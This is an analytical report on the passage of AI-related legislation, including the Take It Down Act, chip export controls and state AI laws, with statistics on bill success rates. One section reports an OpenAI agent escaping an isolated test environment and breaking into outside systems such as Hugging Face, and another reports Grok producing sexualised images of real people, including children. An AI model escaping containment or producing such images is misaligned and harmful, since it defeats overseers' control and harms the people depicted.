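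Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced their bill in June 2024, more than eight months after the incidents. Public attention to a school scandal would normally have faded by then, but the families kept giving interviews and visiting Congress, so the bill did not depend on the initial news coverage.

The bill made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone, including AI fakes, without their consent, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. It also required social media and similar sites to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

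The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Take It Down Act that summer, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 3 December 2024, which left the House a month to act. House leaders put the text into a stopgap funding bill of more than 1,500 pages, needed to prevent a government shutdown. Elon Musk and Trump, then the president-elect, attacked the package as bloated, and the leaders replaced it with a much shorter one that left out most of the extra measures. The Act lapsed on 3 January 2025, although hardly anyone in Congress had opposed it.

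Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill on 16 January. FastDemocracy's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* lists co-sponsors from both parties, including the Democrat Cory Booker and the Republican Bill Cassidy. Cruz now chaired the Commerce Committee, and the Senate passed the bill on 13 February, again without objection. In early March Melania Trump, the first lady, held an event at the Capitol to support it, and in a televised address the next day the president asked Congress to pass it.

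A House committee approved the bill 49–1 in April. The full House passed it 409–2 on 28 April, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*. Rogers (2026) put the near-unanimous votes in a category he called "something strange is happening". The House and Senate texts were identical, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, so the chambers had nothing to negotiate. Trump signed the bill on 19 May (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signed S. 146 into Law*, 2025), 123 days after its reintroduction.

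Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025) reported objections from encryption advocates and the view that the bill was only "half-right". Platforms risk a penalty for leaving up an illegal image but not for removing a lawful one in good faith, and they have only 48 hours to decide, so a cautious company may delete whatever someone complains about. Critics also worried about encrypted services, which can't see what their users send.

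But many of these critics wanted to amend the takedown rules and did not oppose punishing people who publish the images. None of them persuaded a senator to object. Large platforms such as Meta and Snap supported the bill, which required fairly little change from them because their own rules already banned these images. They also had a year to prepare, since the removal duty did not begin until 19 May 2026.

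Prosecutors could use the criminal part immediately. The first conviction came in April 2026, according to Leodex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law*. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty and sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. By September it was collecting complaints about platforms that missed the deadline, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). These actions don't show how often platforms remove images in time, or how often they delete lawful ones, as the critics feared.

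### The DEFIANCE Act and two larger scandals

The DEFIANCE Act deals with almost the same harm, but the incident behind it had a far more famous victim. In late January 2024, sexual AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where a single post got about 45 million views. Within days Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the bipartisan bill, which would let victims of such images sue the people who made or shared them. He could move so quickly partly because Congress had already created a federal right to sue over intimate images in 2022. The Congressional Research Service notes that members proposed to extend that right, or create a similar one, for images made with AI.

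Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, blocked Durbin's first request for unanimous consent in June 2024, saying the bill was too broad. The Senate passed it in July, but the House did not vote on it before the Congress ended.

Durbin reintroduced the bill in 2025. In early January 2026, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photos that others had posted. At its peak, Grok produced more than 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to analyses cited in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Some of the victims were children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European Union and Britain opened investigations.

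The Senate responded by passing the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent on 13 January. So the Senate can pass a finished bill within about two weeks of an incident if nobody objects. The House had not voted by August, and the bill will lapse for a second time on 3 January 2027 unless it passes.

The Grok scandal also happened midway through the year that platforms had to prepare for the Take It Down Act. Prosecutors could charge people who published the images, but X did not yet have a federal duty to remove them within 48 hours. Lau and colleagues add that many experts saw a broader problem, which was that the rules dealt with images after publication and did not require companies to build safer image generators.

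Both deepfake bills passed the Senate twice without objection, but only the Take It Down Act passed the House. It had the first lady's endorsement and a powerful Republican sponsor. The DEFIANCE Act's lead sponsors were a Democratic senator who had lost his chairmanship when Republicans took the Senate in 2025 and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the best-known progressive Democrats. House leaders may also have felt that the Take It Down Act had already dealt with sexual deepfakes.

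### Election deepfakes after the New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The harm was specific, and Klobuchar, Josh Hawley and two colleagues had already introduced a bill in September 2023 to ban deceptive AI content about federal candidates. A second bill, to require labels on political advertisements made with AI, followed in March 2024.

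Klobuchar chaired the Senate Rules Committee, which handles elections, and it approved both bills in May. In July she asked the Senate to pass them by unanimous consent, but Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, objected that they would restrict political speech. Klobuchar then needed 60 votes and several days of floor time shortly before an election, and got neither.

The incident was as narrow as the school cases, but the proposed ban on deceptive content would have affected much more speech. Such a ban draws more opposition than a ban on sexual deepfakes, which few people will publicly defend, because many people will defend the freedom to mock a politician. It also requires someone to separate lies from parody during a campaign, and each party can imagine the other abusing that power.

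The Federal Communications Commission had also acted by then. It ruled 18 days after the robocall that an existing law on automated calls covered AI voices, and it later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. The ruling applied to calls like the one voters had received but not to fake videos or online advertisements, and it probably made a new law seem less urgent.

Members were still introducing bills on the subject two and a half years later. The AI Ads Act of July 2026, from the Democrats Adam Schiff and Ro Khanna, is narrower. It would clarify that an existing ban on fraudulently claiming to speak for a campaign covers AI-generated content, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Federal Election Commission had already interpreted the ban that way in 2024, so the bill would mostly make that interpretation harder for a later commission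 to reverse. Its sponsors introduced it about three months before the midterms, probably too late to affect them.

### Chatbots and teenagers' deaths

A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. A 16-year-old in California who had confided in ChatGPT died in April 2025. Both families sued, and parents testified at a Senate hearing that September. Six weeks later Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to check users' ages.

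The victims were as easy to sympathise with as those in the deepfake cases, and their parents campaigned just as persistently. But an age check also applies to adults and may require them to show identification before using a popular product, so technology companies and digital-rights groups both had reasons to object.

The GUARD Act also competed with other bills. By July 2026 Senator Jon Husted was on a second version of his own bill to protect minors who use companion chatbots, and two other senators had introduced one for older people. In June the House passed the KIDS Act, which requires chatbots to tell minors they are not human, a much milder rule than a ban on companions. Neither the GUARD Act nor the KIDS Act had become law by August.

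The White House can also steer attention towards one child-safety measure and away from another. In July it brokered a deal that let Meta and Google send lower-level executives instead of their chief executives to a Senate hearing on children's online safety. In return, according to Lau and colleagues, the administration backed a bill to increase sentences for sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), named after a 17-year-old victim, James Woods. His parents condemned the deal and said the bill was never meant to be a "political bargaining chip".

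### Security after the OpenAI agent's intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said it was responsible. One of its AI agents, using two of the company's models, had escaped from an isolated test environment and got into several outside systems. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test.

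Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on the day of OpenAI's admission. It would set up a framework for testing the most advanced models before release and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents.

Warner must have been working on the bill before the intrusion, although the timing makes it look like a response. In May 2024 he and Thom Tillis introduced a bill with the same official purpose, to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. Judging by their bill numbers, he also introduced three other technology bills at about the same time in July, on subjects including job training and federal agencies' use of AI. He cannot have drafted four bills in five days, though the intrusion may have affected when he introduced them and how he presented them.

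Warner was the only sponsor and belonged to the minority party. The intrusion's victims were technology companies, and Hugging Face contained the breach. The first kill switch bill in the House came two days after Warner's, and in September a new wave of warnings drew senators' attention to other proposals. None of these proposals, including Warner's, passed before the election, and all will lapse in January.

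The Trump administration preferred voluntary measures. It was already negotiating safety standards with AI companies in July, and it considered an industry-backed watchdog to vet new models. As with the robocall, action by the executive branch gave undecided members of Congress a reason to wait on legislation.

The annual defence authorisation bill that the House approved on 22 July included a narrower version of incident reporting. It would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, with protection for whistleblowers. The programme would not cover a commercial test like OpenAI's, and the provision was presumably written before the intrusion became public. But it had a much better chance of becoming law than Warner's bill because it was part of the defence authorisation.

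### Chip controls in the defence bill

Three bills on exports of the chips that companies use to train and run AI systems had nearly completed the legislative process before a scandal drew attention to them. The United States restricts sales of the best chips to China, but smugglers get some through, and the Trump administration has loosened some of the limits.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. These chips are a generation ahead of the H200 chips that the government allows into China case by case. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking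 machines, and would give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar controls before American ones applied to their companies. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes all three bills, relying partly on reporting by Bloomberg.

Congress had nearly passed a related law in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, and the Senate included it in that year's defence bill. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators removed it from the final text. Jim Banks, its Republican sponsor, later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

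The new bills had broad support well before the autumn. A House committee approved a version of the tracking bill 42–0 in March 2026. According to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), reports emerged in mid-July that all three bills would go into the Senate's defence bill, and the Chinese embassy protested. Roger Wicker, the chair of the Armed Services Committee, agreed to put the tracking bill in a large package of amendments, and the sponsors' allies agreed to do the same with the other two.

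Senate Democrats then blocked the defence bill that month because they opposed Trump's war in Iran. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*) and tied it to a disputed voter identification bill that lacked the votes to pass the Senate. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century, so members expected to finish this one eventually, but not before the election.

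The delay gave opponents more time. On 3 September a coalition led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders to drop the tracking bill. The coalition argued that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips if they believed the US government controlled them. The Dutch government objected to the equipment bill on behalf of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described the industry's campaign and noted that Anthropic had not joined it. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two companies also pressed the administration to remove or soften the provisions.

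Huang resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a woman suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. By 13 November, Speaker Mike Johnson had backed limiting chip sales to China (EconoTimes, *Johnson Backs U.S. Curbs on Chip Sales to China Amid AI Rivalry*, 2026). House investigators questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the export rules. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) describes hostile questions from both parties.

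Shortly before that hearing, committee chair Tim Scott approved the three bills for the final defence package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that he had not previously signalled his support.

The text, the sponsors and the plan to use the defence bill were all in place by July, before the scandal. The GAIN AI Act also had all three in 2025, but it failed when leaders settled the defence bill's final text. The scandal broke just as the new bills reached that stage. It damaged Nvidia's credibility and gave Scott an obvious occasion to declare his support. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) credits the scandal with "breathing new life" into the effort.

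Other changes could also explain why the bills got further than the GAIN AI Act. Democrats had just won both chambers, and Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, was the senior Democrat on Scott's committee and in line to lead it in January. Scott could therefore have delayed the bills by only a few weeks, and companies that expected Warren to write the next version had reason to settle for this one. Negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so. Nvidia had less to lose than before, since it had told investors to expect no revenue from China. The bills might have got just as far without the news about Huang's private life.

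The defence bill had not passed by 3 December. That day John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took a procedural step towards combining it with a farm bill and the stopgap funding the government needed by 11 December. Thune said the text might appear that weekend, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). But Democrats wanted the package to limit military operations against Iran. It was unclear whether Trump and House Republicans would accept that, so the chip bills could still fail.

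Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. Darrell West of Brookings thought that because Trump wanted more military spending, he would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill. Both spoke before a final text was public.

Other sponsors also wanted to use the defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported one attempt in September. The proposal resembled a July bill from Banks and Schiff on how competition law applies when AI companies share information about dangers. It could interest companies that want to slow down together, which several chief executives were proposing at the time.

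### Which conditions hold up?

The cases suggest six conditions that might help a measure become law: a narrow harm, identifiable victims, weak organised opposition, a text written before the incident, the president's support and a larger bill to attach it to. The next table shows which conditions each measure met, with the Take It Down Act's two attempts listed separately and the GAIN AI Act added. Some entries are judgement calls.

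| Attempt | Narrow harm | Clear victims | Weak opposition | Text before incident | President's support | Larger bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None clear | Yes, but it collapsed | Lapsed |
| Take It Down, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Law |
| DEFIANCE, 2024–26 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | None clear | No | Stuck in the House |
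| Election deepfakes, 2024 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | None clear | No | Blocked |
| GUARD Act | Yes | Yes | No | No | None clear | No | Not law |
| Secure AI Development | No | Partly | Untested | Yes | None clear | No | Not law |
| GAIN AI, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Removed |
| Chip bills, 2026 | No | No | No, but weakening | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | Pending |

Cruz and Klobuchar succeeded without a bill drafted before the incident because the families kept campaigning after news coverage faded. Having a finished text did help later, when Congress passed the reintroduced bill in four months. Kingdon's policy windows may therefore stay open longer when victims keep campaigning than when no one does.

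Identifiable victims and a narrow harm seem to help a bill pass the Senate without objection. They weren't enough to get the DEFIANCE Act through the House, and the chip bills nearly became law without either. The number of people a proposal would affect may matter more than the number the incident hurt. The election and chatbot bills both responded to specific harms with rules that would have affected many other people.

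AI measures didn't have to be part of a must-pass bill to become law, and relying on one can be risky. A larger bill that included the Take It Down Act failed in 2024, and negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act from another in 2025. But a must-pass bill may still be the best route for measures that some companies strongly oppose, because a single senator's objection can't block them there.

Weak opposition and presidential support are the best-supported explanations. Every standalone bill that met determined opposition failed. Presidential support was the clearest difference between the two attempts to pass the Take It Down Act, because the harm, the victims and most of the text stayed the same. But the second attempt also had nearly two years to pass instead of just over six months, and the bill's sponsor had become a committee chair. Even without the Trumps' support, a bill with so few opponents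 might have passed later in 2025.

If the chip bills become law, two of the eight attempts will have succeeded. A condition that had no effect but was present in four of the eight attempts would have a 21% chance of being present in both successes (4/8 × 3/7). Someone who checked six such conditions, all independent, would have about a 76% chance of finding at least one that was present in both. Finding one would therefore prove little. The attempts are also well-known cases rather than a random sample, and some involve the same bills and people.

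These cases show that neither sympathetic victims, nor a finished text, nor a unanimous Senate vote guarantees that a bill will become law. They can't show how much difference a president's endorsement makes, because only one of these attempts clearly had one.

They also leave out most AI legislation. The dozens of AI provisions in past defence acts mostly dealt with military and government uses, and few followed a scandal. For the sponsor of an AI safety bill, the chip bills may be a better guide than the Take It Down Act, because well-funded companies fought the chip bills. Supporters of those bills spent more than a year building agreement among committee leaders, and had the bills in a larger package four months before the scandal broke.

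## Do state legislatures and other countries pass AI laws more readily?

State legislatures enacted about 12% of their AI bills in 2025, several times the rate in Congress. Part of the gap comes from how states make laws on any subject, and most of the new state laws place little burden on AI companies. South Korea and Japan also passed national AI laws while their governments lacked a majority in at least one chamber.

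### What the states have passed

State legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker from MultiState, a firm that follows state policy. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024, then 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025. The number of laws rose by 45%, but the share of bills that became law fell from about 16% to 12%.

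Copying between states may explain some of the fall. Virginia state senator Saddam Salim told Cardinal News (2026) that legislators usually look at what other states do and "replicate what's good". One idea can therefore lead to bills in many states but laws in only a few.

By March 2026, legislators in 45 states had introduced another 1,561 AI bills, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. If the second half of 2026 follows the pattern of 2025, the year will end with about 143 new laws, or 9% of the bills introduced by March. The success rate has therefore probably fallen again, although the bill and law counts come from different trackers.

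The trackers' counts differ less for states than for Congress. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 150 state AI laws and Brennen counted 159, plus 37 on data centres. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) has much lower numbers because it counts only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Even so, nearly 10% of those bills (20 of 210) had become law or passed both chambers.

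MultiState's breakdown of its 144 laws shows how few of them regulate AI businesses.

| What the law does | Laws in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 | 46% |
| Puts specific duties on private developers or users of AI | 28 | 20% |
| Requires nothing, for example by creating a task force | 27 | 19% |
| Puts duties only on public bodies | 22 | 15% |

The average state legislature doesn't pass many more AI laws than Congress. The 144 laws come to just under three per state, while Congress enacted two or three a year in 2023 and 2024. State legislators introduced far fewer bills, an average of 24 per state in 2025, compared with 196 a year in Congress. Congress has more members than any state legislature, and many states limit how many bills each member can introduce, according to *State Legislatures Overview*, a guide from the dental education association ADEA. Some of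 the bills that lower Congress's success rate might never be introduced in a state with such a limit.

### Rules that make states different

States also give the minority party fewer chances to stop a bill. In 2026 one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers in 39 states, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*. Republicans controlled 23 and Democrats 16. The other 11 had divided government.

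Few states have anything like the filibuster. Curry and Oldham (2024) read the rules of all 99 state chambers (Nebraska has only one) and found that 72 let a simple majority end debate. The other 27 have some supermajority rule, but many of these are weaker than the US Senate's. Axios' *First look* (2021) reported that only seven state senates combined a high vote requirement with no time limit on speeches.

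Even a supermajority rule for ending debate matters only if the majority party has too few seats to meet it. Maryland's Senate needs three-fifths of its members to end debate, but Democrats hold more seats than that. Stanford HAI counted 28 AI laws in Maryland from 2016 to 2025, more than in any state except California. Curry and Oldham's *When Politics Is Not Pivotal* (2025) questions whether supermajority rules necessarily give a minority a veto.

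Deadlines come sooner in the states. An old count by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states limited the length of their regular sessions. Colorado's lasts 120 days. Many states also have a "crossover" deadline, after which a bill that hasn't passed its first chamber can't go to the second. These deadlines force leaders to decide on a bill, but they often drop it or hold it for another year.

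Most state constitutions also limit a bill to a single subject. That makes it harder for states to combine many AI provisions in one law, as Congress does in its defence acts. Proposals that Congress would add to a larger bill are more likely to pass as separate bills in a state, so the published passage rates exaggerate how much better states do.

States may pass a larger share of all bills, not only those on AI. Virginia's legislature passed 1,156 of the 2,366 bills introduced in its 2026 session, or 49%, according to Williams Mullen's *General Assembly "Hot Topic" Bills* (2026). The 12% rate looks low by comparison, but Virginia is only one state, and a fair test would need each state's overall passage rate for the same year.

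### AI bills in divided states

If divided government were a major obstacle, states with divided governments should enact fewer AI laws. Brennen reports that 61% of Republican-controlled states and 69% of Democratic-controlled states had enacted at least one by July 2026. In total, 29 states had done so, so the percentages imply 14 Republican-controlled states, 11 Democratic-controlled states and 4 of the 11 divided states.

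Texas, Montana, North Dakota and Nevada are the four states that hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and only Nevada is divided. Without them, the figures are 25 of 36 unified states (69%) and 4 of 10 divided states (40%). If party control made no difference, a share this low among divided states would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Pennsylvania and Michigan, both divided, meet for most of the year, so the gap may have narrowed since July.

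The 2025 figures suggest that divided government has a smaller effect. Twelve states were divided that year, and 46 of the 50 states enacted an AI law, so at least eight divided states did. But a state counts toward the 46 even if it enacted only one law, which might just set up a task force or ban sexual deepfakes. Divided government could have more effect on bills that regulate companies.

Divided government stopped an AI bill in Virginia in 2025. The legislature, where Democrats narrowly controlled both chambers, passed a bill to regulate "high-risk" AI systems, with civil penalties for companies that broke the rules. The vote was 51–47 in the House and 21–19 in the Senate, according to Plural's *HB 2094* (2025). Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March, and the House let the veto stand. CIO Dive quotes his objection that the bill would put "onerous burdens" on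 business owners.

That November, Democrats won the governorship and gained seats in the House. Yet in the 2026 session, legislators scrapped most AI bills or shelved them until 2027, as VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reported. Many stopped in a House committee chaired by Cliff Hayes, a Democrat. He said an AI bill must not conflict with the state's data protection law, cost much money or endanger federal broadband funding. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws had put more than $800 million of Virginia's broadband funding at risk.

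The threat may not have been the only reason. Hayes also thought many of the bills were premature and poorly designed. Salim, whose bill the committee shelved, called Trump's order a "smoke screen". The committee even postponed bills to protect children from chatbots, although the order exempted child safety laws. Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored one of them, pointed out that the White House had warned Utah about a child safety bill despite the exemption.

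Brennen found no clear national link between broadband funding and AI laws. States that had passed no new AI law by July averaged $921 million in funding, compared with $742 million for states that had. But the first group included California, which usually acts late in the year, and a single California law would reverse the difference.

Virginia did pass AI measures that required little of companies. They included guidance for schools, a pilot programme for AI in teaching, and a study of whether independent organisations could verify the safety of AI systems. A bill on police use of AI failed, and so did one requiring developers to disclose information about their models. The change of party control removed the threat of a Republican veto, but the majority party's own committee then stopped many of the bills.

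### California's veto and what followed

In 2024, California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a fellow Democrat. Their party held large majorities in both chambers of the legislature, which had passed the bill. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

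OpenAI, Google, Meta and some prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it regulated models by size and cost, so it could miss smaller but dangerous ones while giving the public a false sense of security. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it hadn't overridden a veto in more than four decades.

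Newsom instead asked a group of experts to study the problem. In their final report, in June 2025, they warned of "irreversible harms" and recommended safety rules, more transparency and protection for whistleblowers, according to Stanford HAI. Wiener then expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits or a way to shut a model down. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

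The bill's supporters therefore lost a year and several of its strongest requirements to the veto. Some of the lost ideas have returned in other states. New York enacted a law similar to SB 53 in 2025, and in 2026 Illinois legislators passed a bill that adds yearly outside audits. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections. A count of California's laws would show a failure in 2024 and a success in 2025, even though much of the second bill came from the first.

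### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado's AI Act ran into trouble only after the governor signed it. The legislature passed the act on the last day of its 2024 session, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. The law was meant to stop AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. Companies would have had to assess and manage the risks of such systems and tell people about them.

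Governor Jared Polis signed it that May "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He hoped legislators would improve it before it took effect in February 2026. That left nearly two years to agree on changes, and Democrats controlled the whole state government.

They failed to agree in the regular session of 2025. Polis put the subject on the agenda of a special session in August, called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. On Sunday 24 August, Democratic leaders thought they had a deal between consumer groups, unions and technology companies. By Monday morning the deal was collapsing, mainly over how far developers and the businesses using their systems should be liable for discrimination, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

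Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the law's main author, gave up and reduced his bill to a delay of the law's start until 30 June 2026. Brianna Titone, the House sponsor, took her name off the bill in protest. The dispute was largely within the Democratic majority. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the delay passed 48–14 in the House and 29–3 in the Senate, with Democrats casting all but two of the votes against it.

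After xAI sued, the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law, or any replacement, until two weeks after the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction. Rodriguez introduced the replacement on 1 May, after two years of argument. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May.

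Colorado's replacement law was also much weaker. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that legislators removed the duties to manage risk and assess a system's impact. Companies must still tell people when AI has an important role in a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the AI's role. The person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, the latter only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 the office must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before acting.

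Colorado delayed its 2024 act and then replaced it. The original never took effect, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) noted in *A view from DC* on 20 November, and the replacement is due to start on 1 January 2027. Even then, enforcement may begin slowly. The attorney general published draft rules in October and said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 more months in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

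Colorado's narrower bills did better that year. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by legislative staff, lists new laws on children's use of chatbots, AI in psychotherapy and health insurers' use of AI. Polis vetoed a bill to restrict companies' use of surveillance data to set individual prices and wages, so having one party control both the legislature and the governorship didn't guarantee his signature.

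### South Korea, Japan and Canada

South Korea passed its AI framework law during a period of unusually severe divided government. The opposition Democratic Party held a clear majority in the National Assembly, the country's only legislative chamber, and President Yoon Suk Yeol had vetoed more than 20 bills. He declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. Twelve days later, it passed the AI law almost unanimously.

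The law combined 19 earlier bills. Much of it promotes the industry by supporting research, data centres and training. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). When the law took effect in January 2026, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

Japan's parliament passed the country's AI law in May 2025, seven months after the ruling coalition of Liberal Democrats and Komeito lost its majority in the lower house. The coalition still had a majority in the upper house, but the other parties could have blocked the bill in the lower house by uniting against it. The law requires the government to write a national AI plan and creates a headquarters, led by the prime minister, to coordinate the work. Companies have a duty to cooperate but face no penalties if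 they don't.

Canada's government tried to pass a more ambitious law and failed. Justin Trudeau's Liberals, who lacked a majority in the House of Commons, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. It would have regulated high-impact AI systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue for the worst offences. Critics complained that the bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations and that the government had consulted too few people before writing it.

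The bill entered committee in 2023 and never left. In autumn 2024 a dispute over government documents took up most of the Commons' time. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session, and unfinished bills lapsed.

Power was divided to some extent in all three countries, so division can't explain why South Korea and Japan passed AI laws and Canada didn't. South Korea is the most similar to the United States, because its voters elect the president and the legislature separately. In Japan and Canada, the prime minister depends on parliament, and a government without a majority has to bargain with other parties or risk falling. These cases show that an AI law can pass under divided power if the main parties support it, but three cases can't show how much division usually matters.

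### Why promotional laws pass more easily

Japan's law and Canada's bill differed most in what they required of companies. A law that funds research or orders a national plan offers benefits to universities, ministries and industry, and all taxpayers share its cost. A binding rule puts much of its cost on particular companies, which then have good reason to oppose it.

Binding rules also require more decisions. Legislators have to settle which companies to cover, what they must do, who enforces the rules, how large the penalties are and who can sue. Suppose they have an 80% chance of agreeing on each question, and a law needs agreement on all five. If the questions are independent, the chance of a law is only 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). In practice they rarely are, because one side can concede on penalties in return for a narrower definition. But one unresolved question can still prevent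 a deal, as liability did in Colorado.

A promotional law can leave most of these questions to officials or a later legislature. Some binding laws do the same, though Canada's experience suggests that this can itself create opposition. Legislators can also get a bill passed by removing duties from it. Texas passed a broad AI law in 2025 after legislators limited many of its requirements to public bodies, according to MultiState.

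The European Union passed a broad, binding AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, about three years after the European Commission proposed it. Brennen, however, describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of American states' efforts to pass wide-ranging protections against discrimination by AI. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, found in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that legislators were turning to narrower rules for specific products.

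Companion chatbots are the clearest example. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them in the first half of 2026, and 14 became law, eight in Republican-controlled states and six in Democratic ones. These laws require companies to warn users that a chatbot isn't human and to address risks such as self-harm. The parties disagreed about age checks and parental controls, which Republican bills were more likely to include. But most of the new laws built on ones that California and New York had passed in 2025, so their sponsors had existing text to start from.

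## When is legislative activity mistaken for progress?

Senators can "unveil" either a short outline of an AI law or a bill that a committee has already approved, and news reports may describe both in much the same way. But bills at later stages are much more likely to become law. In the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), fewer than 2% of the bills introduced became law, compared with about 29% of those that passed one chamber.

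### How much does each step raise the chances?

The table shows the progress of bills through that Congress. Its figures are the sum of the official counts for 2023 (Congressional Record, *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity*, 2024) and 2024 (Congressional Record, *Final Resume of Congressional Activity*, 2026).

| Step | Bills | Share that became law |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 16,202 | 1.7% |
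| Sent to the floor by a committee in the first chamber | 1,378 | At most 20% |
| Passed by the first chamber | 935 | 29% |
| Passed by both chambers | 273 | Nearly all |

The 20% is a maximum because some laws skipped the committee stage. Bills that got through committee were therefore up to twelve times as likely to become law as introduced bills overall, and bills that passed the first chamber were at least about one and a half times as likely as those that got through committee. A contested AI bill would have worse odds at every stage, since the totals include post office namings and other bills that nobody opposed. The rates also don't prove that a markup helps a bill, because chairs tend to pick bills that already have support.

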